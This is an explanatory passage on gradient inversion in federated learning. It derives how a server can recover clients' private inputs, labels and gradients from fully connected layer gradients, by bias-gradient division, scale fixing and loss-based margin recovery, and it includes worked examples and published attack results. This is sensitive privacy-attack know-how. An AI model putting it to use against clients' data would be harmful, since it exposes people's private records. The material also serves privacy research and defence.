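# How the gradients of a fully connected layer reveal its inputs, outputs and input gradients in federated learning

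## What a client sends and what the observer already knows

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with the people or organisations who own it. These participants, called clients, send a central server their corrections to the model, and the server coordinates the training. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) proposed the method at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, because the photos and typed text on a phone are good training data but private. Google's phone keyboard now uses the method, and *SoK* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on such systems, also mentions uses in healthcare and finance.

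The corrections a client sends are usually gradients. A neural network uses many adjustable numbers, its weights and biases, to turn an input into an output. A loss function measures how wrong the output is on a given example. The gradient is the list of derivatives of that loss, one for each adjustable number, and training moves each number a small step opposite in sign to its derivative. Since the derivatives depend on the example, anyone who sees them can try to work out the example from them. For the fully connected layer, a very common building block, this takes mostly school algebra.

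### One round of training

At the start of round t the server holds the current weights w_t. It picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them w_t. Each chosen client k runs the model on its own n_k examples, works out how the weights should change, and sends the result back. The server combines the results into w_{t+1}, the weights for the next round.

McMahan and colleagues describe two versions, which differ in how much work a client does before it answers. In FedSGD (federated stochastic gradient descent) the client computes one gradient g_k, averaged over its examples, and returns it. The server then updates

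w_{t+1} = w_t − η Σ_k (n_k / n) g_k

where η is the learning rate (the size of the step) and n is the number of examples across all the clients. In FedAvg (federated averaging) the client takes many small steps on its own copy of the model and returns the new weights, which the server averages. A client with 600 examples that makes 20 passes over them in minibatches of 50 takes 240 steps before the server hears from it.

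Working backwards from a client's update is much harder under FedAvg than under FedSGD. With FedSGD, the server receives a gradient that the client computed at weights the server chose. If the client instead takes its single step locally and returns the new weights, the server can subtract them from w_t to get the same gradient times η. After 240 local steps, though, the difference is η times the sum of 240 gradients, each computed at slightly different weights, and the server knows only the weights for the first. Du and colleagues prove that reconstruction becomes much harder as the number of local steps grows. Most published derivations assume FedSGD, as do those below.

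McMahan and colleagues average the gradient over the client's examples, while some other authors sum it. The two results differ by a factor equal to the number of examples, which the server normally knows.

### Who is looking

The observer is anyone who sees both a client's gradient and the model's weights, usually the server or someone who has broken into it. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey of the field, distinguishes honest-but-curious servers, which can inspect every message that clients send but can't tamper with the training, from malicious servers, which can do both.

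*Inverting Gradients* (Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues, 2020) describes the honest-but-curious server in more detail. The server may store each client's update separately and analyse it for any length of time, but it may not change the model's architecture to suit the attack or send out weights that differ from the model under training. According to Du and colleagues, the server knows the gradient, the model, the dimensions of the data and the number of examples by default. Clients cannot detect this kind of attack, because the server follows the protocol in its dealings with them.

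A malicious server has more power but runs a greater risk of being detected. Early attacks inserted extra layers into the model, which clients could easily spot because they agree on the architecture in advance. Later attacks altered only the weights. In *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025) examined four recent attacks that their inventors had called stealthy, and found that clients could detect them by looking for statistically improbable weights and odd jumps in the loss.

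### The layer and the loss

A fully connected layer takes a vector x of n numbers and produces a vector z of m numbers:

z = Wx + b, or entry by entry, z_i = Σ_j W_ij x_j + b_i

The weight matrix W has m rows and n columns, and the bias b has m entries. Each row of W and its bias entry make up one neuron. Some networks leave out b, and so do some papers. *GDBR* (Zhang and Chow, 2024), for example, drops it for simplicity when deriving the facts below. Whether the real layer has a bias matters a good deal to an observer.

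An activation function usually follows the layer. In most work on this subject, it is ReLU (rectified linear unit), a_i = max(0, z_i), which keeps positive numbers and replaces the rest with zero. Its slope is 1 where z_i > 0 and, by convention, 0 elsewhere.

The last layer of a classifier has one output per class, and softmax turns these outputs into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

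The label is a one-hot vector y, with a 1 at the true class and 0 everywhere else. Cross-entropy loss is L = −log p_c, where c is the true class. The loss is near zero when the model confidently predicts the true class and very large when it confidently predicts a different one.

### Three facts from the chain rule

Write ∇z for the output gradient, the vector whose entry i is ∂L/∂z_i, and likewise ∇W, ∇b and ∇x for the derivatives of the loss with respect to W, b and x. All vectors are columns. (Lecture notes often write ∇z as a row. Clark, in *Computing Neural Network Gradients*, a handout for a Stanford course, does so, and his formulas carry an extra transpose as a result.)

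Start with a single weight W_ij. It appears in z_i and in no other output, and there it multiplies x_j. Raising W_ij by a tiny amount therefore raises z_i by x_j times that amount, and the chain rule gives

∂L/∂W_ij = (∂L/∂z_i)(∂z_i/∂W_ij) = ∇z_i · x_j

Arranged in a matrix of the same shape as W, these entries are

**∇W = ∇z xᵀ**

The tutorial *Backpropagation through a fully connected layer* derives the weight gradient from the full table of derivatives of every output with respect to every weight. For a 128 × 128 image and 100 outputs, this table has over 160 million entries. Nearly all of them are zero because each weight affects only one output, so the gradient reduces to the 1.6 million products ∇z_i x_j.

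The bias is easier. Entry b_i appears only in z_i, with slope 1, so ∂L/∂b_i = ∇z_i and

**∇b = ∇z**

An input x_j is different in that it feeds every output, with slope W_ij into output i. Its effect on the loss is the sum over all these routes, ∂L/∂x_j = Σ_i W_ij ∇z_i, which in matrix form is

**∇x = Wᵀ∇z**

A small example with two outputs and three inputs:

- Suppose x = (1, 0, 3), ∇z = (2, −1), and W has rows (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, −1).
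- Then ∇W has rows (2, 0, 6) and (−1, 0, −3), ∇b = (2, −1), and ∇x = (2, −1, 5).

In a deep network, a layer's input x is the previous layer's activation a, so its ∇x is the previous layer's ∇a. Passing back through a ReLU keeps the entries of ∇a where z_i > 0 and sets the others to zero. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients, repeats these steps from the last layer to the first.

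The chain has to start somewhere, and for a classifier it starts with the loss. Substituting softmax into cross-entropy gives

L = −z_c + log Σ_j exp(z_j)

The derivative of the first term with respect to z_i is −1 if i is the true class and 0 otherwise, which is −y_i. The derivative of the second term is exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j), which is p_i. So for the last layer

**∇z = p − y**

If a model gives three classes the probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the second is correct, then ∇z = (0.7, −0.8, 0.1).

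The position of an honest-but-curious server in a FedSGD round, for one layer and one example, is then as follows.

| Quantity | Size | Does the observer have it? |
|---|---|---|
| W, b | m × n, m | Yes, the server sent them |
| ∇W, ∇b | m × n, m | Yes, the client returned them |
| x | n | No; in the first layer this is the private data |
| z, a | m each | No |
| ∇z | m | Only through ∇b, if the layer has a bias |
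| ∇x | n | No |
| p, y | number of classes | No; y is the private label |

### Outer products, rank and the pseudoinverse

Three pieces of linear algebra recur in nearly every attack on such a layer. The product ∇z xᵀ of a column and a row is an outer product, a matrix that holds every entry of one vector times every entry of the other:

- The column (1, 2) times the row (3, 4) gives a matrix with rows (3, 4) and (6, 8).
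- Both rows are multiples of (3, 4), and both columns are multiples of (1, 2).

∇W already accounts for most of the leak because each of its rows is the private input x multiplied by a scalar. Any nonzero row therefore reveals x up to a scale factor.

The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its rows that are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a linear combination of the others. Counting columns gives the same number.

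- The matrix with rows (3, 4) and (6, 8) has rank 1, since the second row is twice the first.
- Change the 8 to a 9 and the rank becomes 2.

The outer product of two nonzero vectors always has rank 1. The weight gradient for that 128 × 128 image has 1.6 million entries, but for a single example, each entry is the product of one of 16,384 inputs and one of 100 output derivatives.

The pseudoinverse matters because weight matrices are rarely square, and only a square matrix can have an ordinary inverse. For any matrix A, the pseudoinverse A⁺ maps a vector v to the shortest vector u that minimizes ‖Au − v‖. If the columns of A are independent (full column rank), A⁺ = (AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ, and A⁺ recovers u exactly from Au. If the rows are independent (full row rank), A⁺ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹, and A⁺ gives an input that A maps to v, though it may not be the original one.

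- Full column rank: the column A = (3, 4) turns the number 2 into (6, 8), and A⁺ = (3, 4)/25, as a row, turns (6, 8) back into 2.
- Full row rank: the row A = (3, 4) turns the vector (2, 1) into 10, and A⁺ turns 10 into (1.2, 1.6), which A also sends to 10.

### How people stopped believing that gradients were safe

In making the early case for federated learning, McMahan and colleagues argued that updates can never contain more information than the raw data and "will generally contain much less". The first claim follows from the data processing inequality, but the second is a guess, and for small batches it looks like a bad one. Their own fully connected test network for handwritten digits has 199,210 parameters, while a digit image has 784 pixels, so a gradient from one image supplies about 254 derivatives per pixel. Having more equations than unknowns doesn't guarantee a solution, but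 it means the size of the update gives no reason to think the image can't be recovered.

The same paper partly acknowledges this in a footnote. If a model's input is a list of which words occur in a text, the nonzero gradients reveal exactly which words the user typed. The footnote describes dense models as a harder target, "though attacks are still possible".

In *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning via Additively Homomorphic Encryption* (2017, final revision January 2018), Phong, Aono and colleagues pointed out that an honest-but-curious server could learn local data from a 2015 system by Shokri and Shmatikov, in which participants trained a neural network together by sharing part of their updates. Dividing a weight's derivative by the derivative of the same neuron's bias gives the input that the weight multiplies. To prevent this leak, they used encryption that lets a server add up updates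 without reading them.

The division needs a fully connected layer that takes the data directly, and image models typically start with convolutional layers, which reuse a small set of weights across the whole picture. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, got around this by searching instead of solving. "For a long time, people believed that gradients are safe to share", they wrote, and their attack, now the standard example of gradient matching, needs little beyond the gradient and the model:

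1. Make up a random input x′ and a random label y′.
2. Run the model on them and compute the gradient ∇W′ that they produce.
3. Measure the squared distance ‖∇W′ − ∇W‖² to the client's real gradient.
4. Adjust x′ and y′ to reduce that distance, and repeat.

On images from four standard datasets, the recovered pictures had a mean squared error below 0.03, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. An earlier method that used a generative model had an error above 0.2. On text, the search recovered sentences almost word for word. Zhu and colleagues also noted that in training without a central server, any participant can recover its neighbours' data this way.

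Zhu and colleagues obtained this result with randomly initialised weights and with the smooth sigmoid function in place of ReLU, because step 4 differentiates a gradient and so needs a twice-differentiable model. Geiping and colleagues found that the same kind of search worked poorly on trained networks. They measured peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR, in decibels, where higher means a closer likeness). Reconstructions of small images scored 46 on a small untrained network, 13 after that network was trained, and 7 on a trained ResNet, a deeper and more realistic architecture. Their replacement compares only the directions of the two gradients, not their lengths, and favours smooth images. It scored 14 on the trained ResNet but only 18 on the small untrained network, compared with 46 for the older search.

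Gradient matching remains the most common approach, and researchers have begun to combine it with algebraic constraints from the layers. *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (Bouros and Liavas, 2026) keeps Geiping and colleagues' objective but searches only among inputs that the gradients of the fully connected layers allow. Closed-form attacks have advanced further. The honest-but-curious attack in *SPEAR* (2024) reconstructs whole batches of up to about 25 images exactly, and the one in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) recovers 94–100% of ImageNet batches at sizes up to 128.

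## The identities that link weights and weight gradient to outputs and input gradients

After one FedSGD round the observer has W and ∇W but lacks x, z, ∇z and ∇x. For one example and a layer without a bias, the layer's definition and the chain rule connect them:

z = Wx, ∇W = ∇z xᵀ, ∇x = Wᵀ∇z

Each identity has an unknown vector on its right-hand side, so the observer learns nothing from substitution alone. But the observer can multiply ∇W by W on the left or right, and each product contains two of the unknown vectors.

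A small layer with three inputs and two outputs will serve as the example throughout.

- W has rows (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, −1), and the private input is x = (1, 3, 1).
- The output is z = (1 + 2, 3 − 1) = (3, 2).
- Suppose the rest of the network and the loss produce ∇z = (0.5, −1). Then ∇x = Wᵀ∇z = (0.5, −1, 2), where the last entry is 2 · 0.5 + (−1)(−1).
- The client returns ∇W = ∇z xᵀ, with rows (0.5, 1.5, 0.5) and (−1, −3, −1).

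### Multiplying by W from either side

Multiplying from the left gives the input-side identity:

**Wᵀ∇W = ∇x xᵀ**

To prove it, replace ∇W by ∇z xᵀ and move the brackets: Wᵀ(∇z xᵀ) = (Wᵀ∇z)xᵀ, and the bracket is ∇x. In the example, the three rows of Wᵀ are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, −1). The first two copy the rows of ∇W, and the third takes twice the top row minus the bottom one, so Wᵀ∇W has rows

(0.5, 1.5, 0.5), (−1, −3, −1), (2, 6, 2)

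These are x = (1, 3, 1) times 0.5, −1 and 2, which are the entries of ∇x.

Multiplying from the right gives the output-side identity:

**∇W Wᵀ = ∇z zᵀ**

Since ∇W = ∇z xᵀ, we have ∇W Wᵀ = (∇z xᵀ)Wᵀ = ∇z(Wx)ᵀ = ∇z zᵀ. In the example, the dot products of the top row of ∇W with the top and bottom rows of W are 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 and 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. For the bottom row of ∇W, they are −1 − 2 = −3 and −3 + 1 = −2. So ∇W Wᵀ has rows (1.5, 1) and (−3, −2), which are z = (3, 2) multiplied by the entries of ∇z, 0.5 and −1.

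Neither proof uses the loss, the activation function or the other layers, because ∇z contains the effect of everything after the layer. The identities hold exactly at any weights, so in principle, unlike in gradient matching, it doesn't matter whether the network is trained. In practice training has some effect, because ∇z shrinks as the model's predictions improve, and rounding or added noise then destroys more of ∇W.

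### The diagonal, and a slip in a published proof

On the diagonal of ∇z zᵀ, each output meets its own derivative. This gives the diagonal identity, in which ⊙ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry:

**diag(∇W Wᵀ) = ∇z ⊙ z**

In the example the diagonal of ∇W Wᵀ is (1.5, −2), and ∇z ⊙ z = (0.5 · 3, −1 · 2), which agrees.

*Building Gradient Bridges* (Zhang, Chow and Li, 2024) states the input-side, output-side and diagonal identities together as Lemma 1. The paper's attack, GDBR, recovers a client's labels when the client withholds the gradient of the last layer. The lemma is the first step in working from an earlier layer towards that missing gradient.

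The lemma is correct, but its proof derives the diagonal identity from the false claim that ∇z zᵀ is symmetric. In the example, the off-diagonal entries of ∇z zᵀ are 1 and −3. Symmetry requires ∇zᵢzⱼ = ∇zⱼzᵢ for every pair of outputs, so when both vectors are nonzero, ∇z must be a multiple of z. This is true for the loss ½‖z‖², whose gradient is z, but generally not for softmax with cross-entropy.

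The diagonal identity doesn't need symmetry, because entry i on the diagonal of any outer product uvᵀ is u_i v_i by definition. The conclusion and everything that Zhang and colleagues build on it therefore still hold. The mistaken symmetry claim would matter only to someone who used it to infer the direction of ∇z from z.

For calculation, the row-by-row form of the diagonal identity is handier:

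(row i of ∇W) · (row i of W) = ∇z_i z_i

For a layer with 16,384 inputs and 100 outputs, computing the full matrix ∇W Wᵀ takes about 164 million multiplications, while computing only its diagonal takes about 1.6 million. Each diagonal entry needs only one neuron's weights and their gradient, so an observer who sees just part of ∇W can still compute the entries for the neurons whose gradients it includes. Columns work the same way on the input side, where (column j of ∇W) · (column j of W) = ∇x_j x_j. In the example, the three columns give 0.5, −3 and 2, which are the products of the matching entries of ∇x and x.

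The row identity also follows without matrices. If every weight in row i increases by a small fraction ε of its own value, z_i grows by εz_i, no other output changes, and the loss changes by about ε∇z_i z_i. Adding up the effects of the individual weight changes gives ε times the dot product of row i of W with row i of ∇W. Both expressions are the first-order change in the loss, so the dot product equals ∇z_i z_i.

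The row and column forms were in use well before anyone applied them to label recovery. In *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, Du, Hu and Lee (2018) asked why gradient descent keeps the layers of a deep network at similar sizes. They considered training with infinitely small steps, where the squared length of a neuron's incoming weights changes at the rate −2∇z_i z_i. By the column form applied to the next layer, the squared length of its outgoing weights changes at the rate −2∇a_i a_i. For ReLU the two rates are equal, so the difference between the squared lengths never changes. They then trained a three-layer network with small but finite steps, starting all three weight matrices at a squared size of about 0.1. After 10,000 steps the squared sizes were 42.90, 43.76 and 43.68. For an observer, the products ∇z_i z_i thus reflect how much a training step lengthens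 or shortens each neuron's weights.

### The trace form

Adding up the diagonal gives a single number. Write ⟨∇W, W⟩ for the sum of all the products of matching entries in ∇W and W. Then

**⟨∇W, W⟩ = ∇z · z = ∇x · x**

The trace of a square matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries. The trace of ∇W Wᵀ is the sum of the row products and equals ∇z · z. The trace of Wᵀ∇W is the sum of the column products and equals ∇x · x. The two traces are equal because both add up the same mn products of matching entries of W and ∇W, the first by row and the second by column.

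In the example all three expressions come to −0.5:

- ⟨∇W, W⟩ = (0.5 + 0 + 1) + (0 − 3 + 1) = −0.5
- ∇z · z = 1.5 − 2 = −0.5
- ∇x · x = 0.5 − 3 + 2 = −0.5

So if the client increased every weight in the layer by 1% of its value, the loss would fall by roughly 0.005.

A single number is sometimes enough to start an attack, though it reveals much less than a vector. *R-GAP* (Zhu and Blaschko, 2020) describes a closed-form attack that works back from the last layer to the data, starting by computing ⟨∇W, W⟩ for the last layer.

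The trace form also holds for convolutional layers, where the diagonal identity mostly doesn't. Such a layer applies the same small block of weights, called a kernel, at every position in the image, so the kernel's gradient is a sum over positions. Zhang and colleagues multiply that gradient by the kernel entry by entry, add up the products and swap the order of summation, which gives the sum of ∇z · z over all positions. For a kernel that produces a 30 × 30 grid of outputs, this is one known number, the sum of 900 unknown products.

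They avoid this by assuming that the attacker has replaced the network's final pooling layer, which averages each grid into one number, with a convolution that outputs a single position. The sum then has only one term. Zhang and colleagues describe their attacker as honest-but-curious, which seems inconsistent with this step, at least under Geiping and colleagues' definition.

### Putting the bias back

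With a bias, z = Wx + b, so Wx is z − b. The output-side product becomes ∇W Wᵀ = ∇z(z − b)ᵀ, which falls short of ∇z zᵀ by ∇z bᵀ. Since ∇b = ∇z, the observer can compute the missing piece:

**∇W Wᵀ + ∇b bᵀ = ∇z zᵀ**

If the example layer has the bias b = (1, −1) and ∇z is unchanged, the output becomes z = (4, 1). The matrix ∇b bᵀ has rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−1, 1), and adding it to the earlier matrix gives rows (2, 0.5) and (−4, −1). These rows are 0.5 and −1 times z, so the sum equals ∇z zᵀ. On the diagonal, the dot product of row i of ∇W and row i of W, plus ∇b_i b_i, equals ∇z_i z_i.

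The input-side identity needs no correction. The bias doesn't multiply x, so ∇x is still Wᵀ∇z, and Wᵀ∇W = ∇x xᵀ still holds. ⟨∇W, W⟩ therefore still equals ∇x · x, which is −0.5 in the example. But ∇z · z is now ⟨∇W, W⟩ + ∇b · b = −0.5 + 1.5 = 1, so applying the bias-free trace form to a layer with a bias gives the wrong value for ∇z · z.

Zhu and Blaschko leave the bias out of their notation and point out that an augmented matrix and vector cover it. Attaching b to W as an extra column and a 1 to the end of x turns the layer into one without a bias, whose weight gradient is ∇W with ∇b attached as an extra column. Substituting these into the output-side identity gives the bias version directly. Substituting them into the input-side identity gives a larger matrix whose last column, apart from its bottom entry, is Wᵀ∇b = ∇x. This column gives ∇x itself, rather than ∇x multiplied by an unknown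 entry of x, because the extra input is known to be 1.

### The unknown scale

Without that extra input, the observer can compute every product above exactly but can't separate the factors. Suppose the input were cx instead of x, for some nonzero number c, and the output gradient were ∇z/c instead of ∇z. Their product would still be ∇W. The output would be W(cx) = cz, and the input gradient would be Wᵀ(∇z/c) = ∇x/c. Because c cancels in every identity, the observer can't determine c from them.

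| Vector | True values | With c = 2 | With c = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | (1, 3, 1) | (2, 6, 2) | (−1, −3, −1) |
| z | (3, 2) | (6, 4) | (−3, −2) |
| ∇z | (0.5, −1) | (0.25, −0.5) | (−0.5, 1) |
| ∇x | (0.5, −1, 2) | (0.25, −0.5, 1) | (−0.5, 1, −2) |

Every column in the table produces the ∇W that the client returned. The unknown scale c includes the sign.

A nonzero ∇W determines x and ∇z up to a single scalar factor, however many inputs and outputs the layer has. Suppose vectors u and v also satisfy uvᵀ = ∇W, and choose a row i where ∇z_i ≠ 0. That row equals both u_i vᵀ and ∇z_i xᵀ, so v = cx, where c = ∇z_i/u_i. Matching the columns in the same way gives u = ∇z/c.

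In practice the observer doesn't even need the identities to get this far:

1. Take any nonzero row of ∇W, say the bottom one, (−1, −3, −1). This is x up to scale.
2. Multiply it by W to get (−3, −2), which is z up to the same scale.
3. Take a column of ∇W in which that row has a nonzero entry, say the second, (1.5, −3), and divide it by the row's second entry, −3. The result, (−0.5, 1), is ∇z up to the inverse scale.
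4. Multiply this by Wᵀ to get (−0.5, 1, −2), which is ∇x up to the inverse scale.

These four vectors are the last column of the table. The observer has found the direction of all four unknown vectors, using W only to compute z from x and ∇x from ∇z. Step 3 keeps the scales of the guesses tied together. If the observer had used the column (1.5, −3) unchanged, the scale of the guess for ∇z would have been unrelated to the scale of the guess for x.

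So the identities add no information beyond W and ∇W, but they give products that become useful once the observer learns one factor from another source. An observer who has an estimate of z can divide diag(∇W Wᵀ) by it, entry by entry, to estimate ∇z without working out x. Zhang and colleagues do this with activations that they estimate from other data.

How much privacy the unknown scale leaves depends on the data. It leaves almost none for a photograph, because multiplying every pixel by the same positive number only makes the picture brighter or darker, and a person can still recognise the face in it. The sign isn't in doubt either, because pixel values are never negative. A single row of the weight gradient is enough to recover the picture this way. According to *The Resource Problem of Using Linear Layer Leakage Attack in Federated Learning* (Zhao, Elkordy and colleagues, 2023), storing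 a 32 × 32 colour image takes 3,072 gradient entries, which is exactly the number of weights in one neuron that reads the image directly. A medical record is a little safer, because the ratio of a patient's weight to their blood pressure isn't very informative on its own. But an observer who knows the patient's age, or any other nonzero entry, can work out the rest of the record.

The loss function often leaves more than one possible value of c, even though ∇z has to come from a valid label. *Towards Eliminating Hard Label Constraints in Gradient Inversion Attacks* (Wang, Liang and He, 2024) studies classifiers whose last layer has no bias. For that layer, ∇z = p − y, so row r of ∇W is x times p_r − y_r. The paper allows soft labels, which spread some of the weight over classes other than the true one. In the notation used here, its argument is as follows. For any c, let p′ be the probabilities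 that the model would give for the output cz, and let y′ = p′ − ∇z/c. The input cx with label y′ then produces the same gradient that the client sent. The entries of y′ always sum to 1, because those of p′ sum to 1 and those of ∇z sum to 0, so y′ is a valid soft label whenever none of its entries is negative.

In one example from Wang and colleagues, the observer could multiply a row of the gradient by any number from −2.00 to −1.33 and get an input with a valid label. All of these inputs, each with its own label, fit the client's gradient exactly. To choose among them, they needed to know what kind of labels the client used. The observer can also find the right multiplier from bias gradients or one-hot labels.

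For a batch of B > 1 examples, ∇W is a sum of B outer products, one for each example (Bouros and Liavas). In the notation of *SPEAR*, the unknown scale becomes an unknown invertible B × B matrix, provided that the inputs and the output gradients each have full rank and B is no larger than either m or n.

### When a product is zero

The four-step recovery assumes that ∇W has a nonzero row, which is false when ∇z = 0. Every product above is then zero, as is the gradient of every earlier layer, so the observer learns nothing about x. For a classifier, an exact zero means that the model gave the true class a probability of 1, at least after rounding. Wang and colleagues encountered this case in their experiments, and their code returns the model's own prediction as the label. This works in an experiment because the researchers have the input and can run the model on it. A server that receives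 only zeros doesn't have the input, so it can conclude only that the model was right and completely certain.

If only one entry of ∇z is zero, only the corresponding row of ∇W is zero, and any nonzero row still gives x up to scale. An input of x = 0 also makes ∇W zero, and without a bias the observer can't distinguish this case from ∇z = 0.

A layer can produce z = 0 from an input that isn't zero. In the example layer, the input x = (−2, 1, 1) gives −2 + 2 = 0 and 1 − 1 = 0. Any layer with more inputs than outputs has nonzero inputs like this. With ∇z = (0.5, −1) as before, ∇W has rows (−1, 0.5, 0.5) and (2, −1, −1), and ∇W Wᵀ is the zero matrix. The output-side and diagonal identities reduce to 0 = 0 and give no information about ∇z. But ∇W isn't zero, so its rows and columns still reveal the directions of x and ∇z. The observer also knows z exactly, since c times zero is zero for every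 c, but knowing z no longer helps determine the scale of x.

If only some entries of z are zero, the observer can't divide by them to get the matching entries of ∇z, so Zhang and colleagues assume nonzero activations wherever they divide.

In the remaining case, Wᵀ∇z = 0, so ∇x is zero although ∇z is not. This can't happen in the example layer, because its rows are linearly independent, but it can if we replace the bottom row with (2, 0, 4), which is twice the top one. With ∇z = (2, −1), ∇x is then twice the top row minus the bottom row, which is (0, 0, 0). For the old input (1, 3, 1), ∇W has rows (2, 6, 2) and (−1, −3, −1). Wᵀ∇W is zero, but the observer can still read off x up to scale from either row of ∇W. A zero ∇x does hinder attacks on the layers before this one, because it makes all their gradients zero too.

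This happens in real training when a classifier's last layer is initialised with all its weights at zero, a fairly common choice. In the first round, Wᵀ∇z is then zero for every example, so the earlier layers' gradients are all zero and the last layer's ∇W reveals only the features it received. The first update makes the weights nonzero, so from the second round on the earlier layers' gradients generally leak information as well.

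## Fixing the unknown scale: bias gradients, the loss function and the label

Given ∇W from a single example, the observer knows the layer's input x and output gradient ∇z except for one number, the unknown scale. The size of any nonzero entry of x, z, ∇z or ∇x would determine this scale. The bias gradient usually provides it, and in a network without biases the loss function often does.

### Dividing by the bias gradient

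Row i of ∇W is ∇z_i xᵀ, and entry i of the bias gradient is ∇z_i. Dividing the first by the second leaves the input:

**xᵀ = (row i of ∇W) / ∇b_i, for any i with ∇b_i ≠ 0**

If the example layer has its bias b = (1, −1) again, the client returns ∇b = (0.5, −1) along with ∇W. Dividing each row of ∇W by the matching entry of ∇b gives (0.5, 1.5, 0.5) / 0.5 = (1, 3, 1) for the top row and (−1, −3, −1) / (−1) = (1, 3, 1) for the bottom row. Both results equal the private input x, with the correct scale and sign. The observer can then compute the output z = Wx + b = (4, 1) and the input gradient ∇x = Wᵀ∇b = (0.5, −1, 2).

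Phong and colleagues pointed out this division in 2017. It requires no search and no label, and it doesn't depend on the rest of the network. For a batch, it returns a weighted mixture of the inputs unless only one example activates the neuron. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi base their 2026 attack on that exception.

The value of the bias doesn't matter, because only its derivative appears in the formula. *Analysing Training-Data Leakage from Gradients through Linear Systems and Gradient Matching* (2022) states the result for a neuron whose bias and bias derivative are both nonzero, but only the derivative needs to be nonzero. Biases often start training at exactly zero, and their gradients leak just as much in the first round as later.

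In exact arithmetic every usable row gives the same answer. With real gradients it's worth choosing carefully, because of rounding and sometimes deliberate noise. Suppose an entry of ∇W is off by 0.01. Dividing by a bias derivative of 0.5 turns this into an error of 0.02, but dividing by 0.001 turns it into an error of 10. Zhu and Blaschko suggest averaging the estimates from all the rows, which lets one bad row spoil the result. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Readout Bypass Leak the Input?*, give two better options. The observer can use the row with the largest bias derivative, or combine the rows as

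x = ∇Wᵀ∇b / ‖∇b‖²

This is the least-squares fit, which weights each row's estimate by ∇b_i². In the example it gives (1.25, 3.75, 1.25) / 1.25 = (1, 3, 1).

The same paper shows how easily a designer can overlook this leak. It examines classifiers in which a small quantum circuit condenses the input to a few measurements. One design also passes the raw input around the circuit into a linear layer with a bias. That design's original evaluation supported a privacy claim with a membership test, which measures how well an attacker can tell whether a record was in the training data. The paper's new tests also found membership guessing close to chance, but the server can still recover the whole raw record from the bias ratio.

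The paper's experiments used gradient matching instead of the ratio. For this design, the search recovered 9 of 15 wine records and 11 of 15 breast cancer records with a mean squared error of at most one in a million. The other ten records aren't necessarily protected, because the search stopped after 200 steps and the ratio exactly recovers any record whose bias gradient isn't zero.

### From one layer to the whole network

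Proposition 3.1 of Geiping and colleagues extends the division to networks. It applies to a network that has a fully connected layer with a bias, preceded only by fully connected layers, with or without biases. If the output gradient of each of these fully connected layers has at least one nonzero entry, the network's gradients uniquely determine its input. The layers after the biased one can be of any type.

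The proof works backwards from the biased layer:

1. At the biased layer, ∇z = ∇b. Divide a row of ∇W by its bias derivative to get the layer's input x, and compute ∇x = Wᵀ∇b.
2. This x is the activation a of the layer before, so the observer now has that layer's ∇a. ReLU passes the derivative of an active neuron back unchanged, so ∇z_i = ∇a_i wherever z_i > 0.
3. Divide row i of the earlier layer's weight gradient by ∇a_i. The result is the earlier layer's input.
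4. Repeat until the first layer.

For example, suppose a layer without a bias comes before the example layer. Its weight matrix V has rows (1, 0), (1, 1) and (−1, 1), and the private data is u = (1, 2). The layer's output is (1, 3, 1), which ReLU leaves unchanged. The client returns ∇V with rows (0.5, 1), (−1, −2) and (2, 4). The observer already has ∇x = (0.5, −1, 2) from the biased layer, so dividing the third row of ∇V by 2, the third entry of ∇x, recovers u = (1, 2).

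The published proof has a small gap at step 2. It equates the derivatives before and after ReLU, ∇z and ∇a, for any neuron where ∇a is nonzero. But for an inactive neuron, ∇z is zero whatever the value of ∇a. If the only nonzero entries of ∇a belong to inactive neurons, the weight gradient is zero and the attack fails. The proposition therefore needs a nonzero entry in ∇z, not just in ∇a. The 2022 paper on linear systems has the right condition, since it also requires the activation function to have a nonzero slope. An observer can avoid the problem by dividing only nonzero rows of ∇W, which always belong to active neurons.

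The nonzero condition is usually met in practice. Geiping and colleagues found small gradients much more often than zero ones, because training stops after finitely many noisy steps. A malicious server can also make a small gradient larger. Geiping and colleagues suggest swapping two rows of the last layer's weights and biases, which turns confident correct predictions into confident wrong ones.

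### Removing the biases

Zhu and Blaschko observe that "simply removing the bias term can disable this attack". This is correct for the ratio, because without a bias there is no ∇b to divide by. But the designer has to remove the bias from every layer that could start the chain. In the two-layer example, the first layer has no bias, but the second layer's bias still exposes the data.

In a network with no biases, we can find the scale from the last layer, because the loss function determines ∇z from z and the label. A wrong scale makes z too large or too small, and the gradient the loss gives for that z generally doesn't match the ∇z recovered with the same scale.

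### The margin of a two-class classifier

Zhu and Blaschko work this out for a classifier with a single output, the score, and a label y that is 1 or −1. The margin μ = y · score is positive when the model leans towards the right class. They use the logistic loss

L = log(1 + e^(−μ))

whose derivative with respect to μ is −1/(1 + e^μ). (The paper's appendix has an extra factor of μ in this derivative, but the main text has the right result.) By the trace form, the sum of the products of the last layer's weights w and their gradients is ∇z · z. Here ∇z is y times the derivative of L with respect to μ, and z is the score, so

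**⟨∇w, w⟩ = −μ / (1 + e^μ)**

The observer can compute the left-hand side from what the client sent, and has to solve for μ. Some values:

| μ | −2 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 2.51 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⟨∇w, w⟩ | 1.762 | 0.311 | −0.189 | −0.278 | −0.189 | −0.033 |

For negative margins the function falls towards zero, so a positive observed value has exactly one root. For positive margins it keeps falling until μ is about 1.28, then rises back towards zero. A negative observed value therefore has two roots, except at the minimum, where it has one. If the true margin is 0.50, the observer gets −0.189 and can't tell 0.50 from 2.51, which gives the same value.

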